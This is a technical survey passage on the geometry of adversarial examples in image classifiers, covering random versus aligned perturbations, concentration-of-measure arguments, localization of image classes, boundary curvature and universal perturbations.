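A more likely explanation is that ε overestimates the margin. The attack followed a single slope in a straight line, so it could miss a nearer part of the boundary. It did so for some images in one of the traffic sign problems, where random perturbations no longer than ε flipped 1.8% of attackable images. That would be impossible if ε were the true margin. Modest overestimates would also explain the CIFAR-10 rates. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.61, rather than the 1.94 found by the attack, would account for the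 cat's 83 flips, and one at 0.20, rather than 0.39, would account for the aeroplane's 4. In general, a CIFAR-10 image has an even chance of flipping at least once at ten times ε if its true margin is about 60% of ε. For ImageNet, the margin would have to be less than a tenth of ε. That may be true of images very close to a boundary, since the shortest step in the search was about 0.02.

Curvature could also contribute. Suppose the region of the correct class were a ball, with the image one margin inside its surface. Noise moves the image almost entirely sideways, and by Pythagoras a sideways step of ten margins leaves the ball if its radius is less than about 50 margins. If the boundary curved inward this gently in most directions, most draws of noise of that length would therefore change the image's classification. Fawzi and colleagues' results count against this, at least for their networks.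 Their perturbations in subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions were also about ten margins long and almost entirely sideways, but the boundary was no closer than a flat one would have been. Noise ten times as long as ε can also be so strong that the geometry near the original image no longer matters. For the cat, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

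The protection also depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. When a camera moves, thousands of pixels change together, and the component of that change along w can exceed 1/√n of its length. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested such changes on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Shifting the picture changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures. Over all the changes they tried, which included cropping, rotation and overlaid text, the figures were 7.9% of trials and 37.6% of pictures. A model that is robust to pixel noise may therefore not be robust to ordinary changes in a scene.

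### Aligned and random changes

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the same algebra but fixes the size of the change to each coordinate. Aligned changes shift a linear score in proportion to n. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only as √n. In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, aligned changes erased a lead of 5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.1.

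Goodfellow and colleagues used this to argue that adversarial examples don't require extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose network components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If that makes a network nearly linear around its inputs, a single step along the sign of the slope should make it misclassify the input, and in their tests it did. Changing each value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, misclassify the photograph.

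The cancellation also explains why training on noise is a poor defence. Zero-mean noise shifts a linear score by zero on average, so a noisy training image is often no harder to classify than a clean one. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding on MNIST that training with random changes barely reduced errors on one-step attacks. Sutton and colleagues tried six kinds of training noise on CIFAR-10 and found them similarly ineffective. Their strongest pixel-by-pixel noise lowered the bird-and-cat network's accuracy on clean images from 85.2% to 76.4%, while the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose slightly, from 90.0% to 92.4%. The average length of a successful perturbation did increase, from 0.37 to 1.05. They suspect this is partly a selection effect, because the less accurate network misclassified many images near the boundary, which then dropped out of the average.

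Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, developed the objection that the lead may grow with n too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the lead grows as fast as the attacker's shift, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra dimensions. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The change per pixel was almost the same, so the attack was no less visible in the large images, even though they had about fifty times as many dimensions.

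High dimension is also not sufficient for adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the 5,000 pixels in the right half mid-grey, an obvious change of Euclidean length 35. High dimension is not necessary either, since a badly placed boundary can run close to the data even in two dimensions. Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt towards the data.

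The objection refutes the claim that dimension brings the boundary close, but the √n gap remains. In the black-and-white problem, random noise would still have to be far longer than 35 to have much chance of crossing the boundary. The algebra explains why noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby. Even for linear classifiers, the distance to the boundary depends on more than n. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) derives exact formulas for how vulnerable such classifiers are to perturbations that preserve the true label. Whether extra parameters make them more vulnerable depends on the measure of vulnerability and on the regime.

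Tanay and Griffin's experiment may not apply to photographs, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels but no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. The distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks causes this.

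### From errors in noise to the distance of the boundary

The formula for a flat boundary also works in reverse. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an input, then Φ(−d/σ) = μ, where d is the distance to the nearest error. Hence

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, typical noise of this strength has length 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its length is 5.54, more than twenty times that distance.

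Ford and colleagues checked the relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent found. Most images lay close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from that line, with errors further away than the formula gives. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

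They also plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space, each containing a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with an attack. In one slice, through a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. Both errors lay in the same connected region, whose edge was nearly straight. But the relation applies to only one boundary at a time. An attack allowed to choose any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

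Ford and colleagues argue from this evidence that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. In their view, an adversarial example is the nearest point in a set of errors that random noise also occasionally reaches. Networks err in noise often enough that we should expect errors nearby, even without the finely scattered pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. The argument is strongest where the boundary is nearly flat, and the MNIST exception shows that the two kinds of error are not always linked.

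For noisy images, part of the argument needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible. The clean image could still be further from any error than its noisy copies are, so Ford and colleagues had to test the relation for clean images by experiment.

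A defence that pushes a flat boundary away must therefore reduce errors on noisy inputs to almost nothing. At σ = 0.1, moving the boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 cuts the error rate from 1% to 3 × 10⁻⁷, and moving it to 1.0 cuts the rate to about 10⁻²³. Ford and colleagues used this link between distance and error rate to check several published defences that other researchers had already broken, such as compressing the image before classifying it. None of these defences improved accuracy on noisy inputs. Measuring that accuracy would have given researchers reason to doubt the defences before anyone devised a better attack.

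The two groups used noise of different lengths, which explains why this result seems to conflict with Sutton and colleagues' conclusion that noise cannot efficiently detect a nearby boundary. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until 1% of the answers were wrong, which takes a length of 24 margins for CIFAR-10 if the boundary is flat. A few hundred draws are then enough to detect the boundary, and the formula converts the error rate into a distance. Sutton and colleagues stopped at a length of ten times ε, where noise almost never crosses a flat boundary. Strong noise can therefore reveal a nearby boundary, but the estimate of its distance depends on the boundary being flat. Randomized smoothing, a way of producing robustness certificates, uses a similar relation between noise and distance.

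### When the margin shrinks to zero

The calculations so far concern single inputs. To show that a whole data set can behave the same way, Sutton and colleagues drew two classes from balls of radius 1 with centres 2ε apart and placed a flat boundary halfway between them. In n dimensions, a random point in a ball, like random noise, has a component of only about 1/√n in any given direction. When n is large, nearly every point is therefore about ε from the boundary, the same distance as the centre of its ball. With 150,528 dimensions, ε = 0.05 and points spread evenly through each ball, the classifier is almost perfectly accurate, but an attack of length 0.06 succeeds on at least 99.97% of points. Random noise of length 2.5, fifty times ε, changes the classification of fewer than three points in ten million.

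The contrast disappears if the gap between the classes closes. Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch, forming one ball with the boundary along the shared face. The classifier still makes no errors on clean inputs, but the typical margin is now about 1/√n, so it shrinks as the dimension grows. Noise of length r moves a point about r/√n towards or away from the boundary, and this distance shrinks at the same rate. The noise is around r√n times as long as the margin, so the two factors of √n in Φ(−√n/δ) cancel.

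Sutton and colleagues proved that the probability of a flip in this case stays above a positive constant however large n becomes, and in their simulations it was almost constant. For large n it approaches arctan(r)/π, which is 25% for noise as long as the radius of the ball and 3.2% for noise a tenth as long. A few dozen noisy copies of an input would then usually expose the weakness. Noise fails to reveal it only when typical inputs stay at a distance from the boundary that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Even a very small distance can keep random noise from crossing the boundary, while an attacker who knows the direction can cross it with a step only slightly longer than that distance.

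## Whether high dimension makes nearby errors unavoidable

The √n gap does not explain why the boundary is near. In 2018, several groups of researchers proposed that high dimension alone could force it to be. Their argument applies regardless of how the classifier works or was trained. It assumes only that the classifier makes some errors and that the data distribution has concentration of measure, meaning that almost all of its probability lies close to any set that is not too small. If the set of errors is not too small, almost every input lies close to an error, and an attacker can reach that error with a small perturbation.

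If both premises held for photographs, no training method could make a classifier robust without also removing nearly all of its errors.

### How a small set can be close to almost everything

If the northern half of a sphere of radius 1 is red, then in three dimensions 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of the red half. In 500 dimensions, 98.7% is. This is because each coordinate of a random point on a sphere in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 when n is 500, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator. By symmetry, this is true wherever the poles are.

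The concentration function α(ε) measures how much of a distribution's probability can lie more than ε away from a set that holds at least half of it. Formally, α(ε) is the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over sets A with μ(A) at least one half, where μ(A) is the probability of A and A_ε is the set of all points within ε of A. A distribution concentrates if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows.

To calculate α(ε), one needs the set that gains least when it expands by ε in every direction. This is a problem in isoperimetry, the study of which sets of a given size have the smallest boundary or neighbourhood. On the sphere, the answer is a cap, the part on one side of a flat cut. The cap that covers half of the sphere is a hemisphere, so no set that covers half, however scattered, gains less than a hemisphere does. In 500 dimensions, α(0.1) is therefore about 1.3%.

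A classifier's errors usually cover far less than half of the distribution. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) handles these smaller error sets by applying concentration twice. Let α(ε) be the largest probability that can lie more than ε away from a set covering at least half of the distribution. If the error set E has probability greater than α(ε₁), the points within ε₁ of E must cover at least half of the distribution. Otherwise, the points farther away would cover more than half, and E, which is more than ε₁ from all of them, could have probability at most α(ε₁). Expanding the neighbourhood of E by a further ε₂ then leaves out at most α(ε₂). On the 500-dimensional sphere, at least 98.7% of all points therefore lie within 0.2 of any error set that covers 2%.

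The theorem applies to any distribution that concentrates, including those of inputs made of many independent parts. Take strings of 10,000 random bits and an error rate of 1%. The least harmful error set consists of the strings with at least 5,117 ones, and a typical string is about 117 flips away from it, or 1.2% of its bits. For strings of a million bits, the distance is about 0.12% of the bits. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, which makes the attack practical for these inputs.

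### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on a problem simple enough to calculate. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. An attacker may move a point only along its own sphere, so its true label never changes.

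Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Its errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√500, so a cap of 1% starts at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is about 0.10 from an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. To double the distance to 0.21, the error rate must fall to one in a million. This is the same relation between errors and distance that Ford and colleagues used for noisy images, with 1/√n as the noise level.

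Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on anywhere from 1,000 training points to an unlimited supply. They compared each network's error rate with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Wherever a million samples were enough to measure the error rate, the distance was close to that of a cap with the same error rate. This held equally for a network with one hidden layer and one with eight.

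One network with two hidden layers was too accurate for that comparison. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The true error rate on that sphere is therefore very probably below 3 in 10 million, and a cap of that size would be at least 0.22 away. The network's errors were somewhat closer than the geometry required.

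The premise that errors exist can also be false. One of the designs squares its hidden values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 axes. It classifies both spheres perfectly if every axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. Training with unlimited data reached such a solution, leaving no adversarial examples on either sphere. With a million examples, the network again made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of its axes had lengths outside this range. The effects of axes that are too long and too short cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by turning the point towards a bad axis, where the effects no longer cancel.

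Gilmer and colleagues then started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps. Lowering the average loss doesn't reliably remove the last errors, even when the network is capable of making none.

### Images in a cube

Images don't lie on a sphere. If each pixel value ranges from 0 to 1, they lie in an n-dimensional cube, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for that case. It doesn't require any errors. Suppose a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube's volume. Then, for inputs drawn from class c, the probability of being misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a point with a different label is at least

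1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has a stray factor of 2 in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

U is the maximum density of class c in the cube, where a uniform distribution has density 1. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3% in any number of dimensions. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 1 amounts to about 0.0026 per value, less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

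The proof starts from a Gaussian distribution, for which half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods among sets of equal probability. Replacing each normal coordinate z with Φ(z) gives a uniform point in the cube and shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Neighbourhoods in the cube are therefore at least as large as those of a Gaussian half-space with a radius about 2.5 times as large.

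The theorem covers perfect classifiers because it counts any change of label, even when the new label is correct for the new point. At U = 1, the result therefore partly means that the classes are too close to separate with a wide margin.

The bound is also uninformative for the usual l-infinity attacks. Its formula is the same for that norm, and at ε = 8/255 it guarantees nothing even with U = 1. A better proof could not improve it much, because if a classifier splits the cube in half across one coordinate, only about 6% of each half lies within 8/255 of the other.

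For photographs, the bound's usefulness depends on U. If U is 1, every possible image is equally likely, so the class would consist almost entirely of television static. A class that occupies a fraction v of the cube has a U of at least 1/v. The bound is uninformative when U exceeds 2πε·exp(πε²), which is 145 at ε = 1 and about 10¹³⁸ at ε = 10, the length that Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on photographs. Even the second threshold is easy to exceed, because slightly narrowing the range of every value greatly reduces the volume in high dimensions. If each of an image's 150,528 values stayed within 99.7% of its range, U would already be above 10¹⁹⁶.

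But an empty bound doesn't mean that robust classification is possible. If all the data were spread evenly over that slightly smaller cube, applying the theorem to the smaller cube would give almost the same guarantee.

In a sharper example, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The enlarged images occupy no volume, because pixels in a block can't vary separately, so U is infinite. Yet the best possible robustness hardly changes. Any classifier for one size works on the other if the images are resized first, so the perturbation that defeats every classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the Euclidean length of the images.

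In their experiments, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to attack without adversarial training. When the networks were adversarially trained, the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the side of the image doubled, in line with the limit. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from training, not from the number of pixels. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than those for 56 × 56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to a lower U for the more varied photographs. The comparison can't establish that, because photographs of cats and dogs also differ from digits in how clearly the classes are separated.

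Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) avoided U by assuming that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian random numbers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise the result as showing that every classifier of such images must have adversarial examples. Gaussian random numbers concentrate, and because the function is smooth, so do the images. If a step of length 1 in the random numbers moves the image by at most L, and a classifier errs on 1% of the images, then at least half of the images are within 2.33L of an error. This bound holds even if the images fill no volume, but it is informative only if L is small. A generator that produces sharply distinct classes may have to change abruptly between them, which would make L large.

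### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the dimension of the data and ε is the Euclidean size of the perturbations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

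The proof compares the region that a classifier assigns to a class with the region's core, the points more than ε from its boundary. Only inputs in the core are safe from perturbations of size ε. If the region is a ball of radius 1 and ε is 0.01, the core has 97% of the volume in three dimensions but only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it in 3,072. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, an isoperimetric result about volumes, implies that no other region within the unit ball has a larger share of its volume in its core. For a class's inputs to be robust, almost all of them must therefore lie in a tiny part of the region.

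Localization is necessary but not sufficient, because all the classes might be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Suppose that each class has a set containing all but a share δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of that probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that errs under attack on at most a share δ + γ of inputs. It gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set. The condition uses 2ε because two neighboring sets each expand by ε.

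In their example on the sphere, one class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a point P and is so dense at P that U is infinite. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, concentration of measure helps the defender by putting nearly all of the spread-out class close to the equator as seen from P. A flat cut at an angle of 0.8 from P then leaves virtually every point of both classes at least 0.5 from the boundary. This is consistent with the theorem about error sets, because the classifier makes almost no errors.

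### People as a counterexample

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people classify them robustly. People do make mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6, so they have an error set. If images concentrated as the theorems require, almost every image would be close to one that people misread. But small changes to an image don't seem to mislead people.

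The human example is suggestive but weak evidence, because Pal and colleagues assert that people are robust without measuring it. People could have nearby errors that nobody has found, since an attacker can't use the gradient of a person's loss as they can a network's, and errors can be very close without ever turning up by chance. Also, if the true label of an image is whatever people see in it, people have no errors by definition, and a theorem that starts from an error set doesn't apply to them. Pal and colleagues also cite networks with robustness certificates, which are stronger evidence.

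Gilmer and colleagues tested whether nearby errors are unavoidable for handwritten digits. They looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST images and is as far as possible from the rest. Separating the set with a flat boundary, perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, gave an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. No trained network has the error set they constructed, but its existence means that the distribution of digits would allow errors to be five times as far away. Adversarial training has also made MNIST networks more robust without lowering their test error, which couldn't happen if they were already as robust as that error allows.

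### Measuring localization in photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three sets of images: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to identify the generator). For each class, they found a box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which the class varies most and least. They calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n for each box. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), on a scale where the cube has side 1.

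As image size increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, this means the average side of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume is e^(−λn), and because λ rises with n, the volume shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows.

With these values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is far too weak to guarantee errors from small changes. U is at least e^(λn), so the guarantee applies only when the mean squared change per value exceeds λ/π. Even at λ = 0.80, a typical value would have to change by half of its full range. The attacks in the same study succeeded with typical changes of less than 0.03.

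The exact values of λ are less certain. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. In many directions, the box's width may therefore reflect the alterations more than the seeds. Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because 30,000 images are barely enough for 27,648 dimensions, and a sample this small makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are.

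Some localization also arises because neighbouring pixels in a sharper picture are more alike, as the enlarged digits illustrate. The box for the whole of Food-30 shrank too. An average class's box had sides 84% as long as the whole dataset's at 32 × 32 and 66% as long at 96 × 96. The classes do become more localized within the data, but much less than within the cube. The boxes also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to assess for real images.

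### Attacks at four resolutions

They therefore tested trained networks in the experiment with shrunken images mentioned earlier, using sizes of 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks in total, covering four types of network for each size and set of images, each trained in four ways: ordinarily, adversarially, with compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs. They then ran projected gradient descent with almost no limit on the perturbation, stopping as soon as the network misclassified the image. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change that was enough to cause errors on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

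For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB between the smallest and largest images. The table converts the results into a typical change per value (the root mean square) and a total Euclidean length. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the network gives. The last two columns give the length needed for a targeted attack as a multiple of the untargeted length, averaged over the possible labels.

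| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 | Targeted multiple, 64 × 64 | Targeted multiple, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.86 | 1.97 |

The trend depends partly on the measure. The change per value fell everywhere, making the attacks harder to see, but the total length of the change rose. If the images had been enlarged without new detail, the limit on total length would have grown by a factor of 6.25 and the change per value would have stayed the same. Instead, the total length grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. Some individual networks did worse than the table suggests. On ResynthDB, the total length for an adversarially trained MobileNet, a compact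 image network, fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

Two of the MobileNet versions were exceptions on ResynthDB, where their figure stayed level or rose slightly between neighbouring sizes. The networks for larger images were also more accurate on clean inputs, so they could still give more correct answers in total under very small perturbations.

One of the four types uses CLIP, a pretrained image model that takes only 224 × 224 pixels, so every image was resized before the network processed it. The number of inputs never changed, yet on Food-30 the necessary change per value still fell at every step, from 0.0020 to 0.0008. The number of inputs therefore can't be the whole explanation. The number of values under the attacker's control and the detail in the original picture both grew, which makes the cause harder to identify.

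Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If the target label takes up a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs at most √(ln(1/V₀)/π) of extra distance. That is about 1.5 for a share of one thousandth, whatever the dimension. The proof expands the target region until it covers half of the cube and then expands it again, much as Mahloujifar and colleagues do with an error set. The extension also assumes that U stays bounded, so it doesn't apply to these photographs either.

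In the experiments, targeted perturbations were nevertheless only 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones on average. For the hardest target label at the largest size, the ratio was between 1.8 and 2.5. It fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it fell at first and then rose above its starting value.

### Why the trend needs another explanation

The theorems apply only where inputs concentrate. There, a classifier can keep its errors far from most inputs only by making almost none, and the networks trained on concentric spheres fit this pattern. Nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition. Their measured localization means the cube theorem doesn't apply to them, and the argument from smooth generators assumes a smoothness that real images may not have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also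 concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Localization doesn't explain the trend either. According to Pal and colleagues' theorem, robust classifiers need localization, so stronger localization at higher resolution removes an obstacle to robustness, yet the trained networks became easier to attack. Training may fail to find robust classifiers that exist, as happened when Gilmer and colleagues trained their ellipsoid network on limited data. Alternatively, the classes may be too close together in the directions the networks use. Other proposed causes are the low dimension of natural data and the size of the network, which the law of robustness links to how smoothly the network can fit its training data.

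Enlarging the digits did not make adversarially trained networks easier to attack, relative to image size. The larger photographs, unlike the enlarged digits, contained more real detail, and even adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable on them. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that it may be greater where classification relies on weaker cues. Fine texture helps a network tell two image generators apart, but an attacker can alter it with very small changes. The extra detail, and the way networks use it, therefore seem a more likely cause than the number of dimensions, although digits and photographs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

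## How far away the boundary is around ordinary inputs, and how it curves

Several groups have measured the decision boundary around individual inputs to trained networks, because concentration of measure does not explain why photographs lie near a boundary. Their results bear on whether adversarial examples occupy small, scattered pockets or broad regions that an attacker can reach in many directions, a question Szegedy and colleagues raised in 2013.

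### Pockets and broad regions

If adversarial examples lie in pockets, an attacker has to aim precisely. Turning a successful perturbation by a few degrees should bring the input back into its correct class, a mixture of two successful perturbations should usually fail, and the distance to the boundary should change abruptly with direction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Goodfellow and colleagues instead placed adversarial examples in contiguous regions, where the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point. If so, many directions should lead across the boundary, mixtures of successful perturbations should work too, and the distance should change gradually with direction.

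The rarity of adversarial examples among random perturbations doesn't show which of these pictures is correct. A step twice as long as the margin crosses a flat boundary in any direction within 60° of the shortest path. That is a wide range of angles, yet random noise of that length almost never crosses the boundary.

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether an adversarial example that an ImageNet network classifies as, say, a puma is cut off from the real pumas. They looked for paths between pairs of images with the same label along which the network's label never changed. They drew a straight line between the two images, and if the midpoint had another label, they moved that point the shortest distance that restored the original label. They repeated this on each half until every sampled point on the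 path had the right label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary images, an ordinary image and an adversarial example, and an ordinary image and static altered to get the same label. They found a path every time, on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images stayed within the ship class, and chains of such lines connected every pair. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether a loop inside a class's region always bounds a surface inside it, which would fail if the region had a hole through it. The results are evidence against classes being split into isolated islands, although sampling along a path could miss a very narrow gap. They don't exclude spikes, because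 a connected region could still approach an image only along a thin thread, depending on the shape of the boundary close to the image.

### Curvature and its sign

A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so a tighter circle has a higher curvature. A surface in n dimensions can curve by different amounts in different directions. At any point on it, a plane containing the normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface) and one direction along the surface cuts the surface in a curve, and the curvature of that curve is the surface's curvature in that direction. Each point has n − 1 mutually perpendicular principal directions, whose curvatures determine the curvature in every other direction along the surface. These are called the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. Every principal curvature has size 1/R on a sphere of radius R and is zero on a flat surface.

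The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary you view it from. Here, curvature is positive where the boundary wraps round the input, like a sphere seen from inside, and negative where the boundary bulges towards the input, like a sphere seen from outside. The sign matters to an attacker who moves sideways, at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary wraps round the input with radius R and the margin is m, a sideways step of √(2Rm − m²) reaches it, which is three margins when R = 5m. If the boundary is flat or bulges towards the input, no sideways step reaches it.

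### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues studied two small networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they used an attack to find the nearest boundary point and calculated the principal curvatures there. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

Many of these curved directions were the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and combined them into a subspace of 200 dimensions, about 6.5% of the total. The boundary was also unusually curved in these directions around images they had not used. Noise confined to the subspace caused far more errors than noise of equal length outside it. Given the subspace's dimension, a random perturbation has a component in it equal to 25% of the perturbation's length. For adversarial perturbations, the component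 was 64% for one network and 60% for the other. For the difference between two images it was only about 10%, so the network is most sensitive in directions where images differ little.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easy an attack is depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape. A flat boundary close to an image is therefore more dangerous than a strongly curved one far away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also note that the link between curved and vulnerable directions is a correlation that researchers have observed in neural networks.

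### One perturbation for most images

Shared directions matter because they let an attacker prepare a perturbation in advance. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single, barely visible perturbation could make a network misclassify most natural images. The same perturbation also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute it. A perturbation v is universal for a length ξ and a failure rate δ if ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[h(x + v) ≠ h(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from the data.

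*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two geometric explanations. The first assumes that the boundary is flat near each image. If the shortest perturbations that change the classifier's answer lie close to an m-dimensional subspace for all images, some vector in that subspace, about √m margins long, changes the answer for most images. But the attacker may have to add the vector to some images and subtract it from others. With two equally common classes and one flat boundary, a fixed vector moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so it fools at most half of the images. In deep networks, m is also usually larger than the number of classes, which makes the predicted perturbation too long to explain what attacks achieve.

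In the second explanation, the boundary curves around most images in the same few directions. A sideways step in one of these directions then crosses the boundary whether the attacker adds or subtracts it, and the same step works for images whose shortest paths to the boundary point in different directions. For images with a margin of 1, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that there is a universal perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where κ is a lower limit on the curvature in most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. The second term is the approximate length of the sideways step. The first is the extra length needed because a random vector in the subspace may point slightly away from the boundary.

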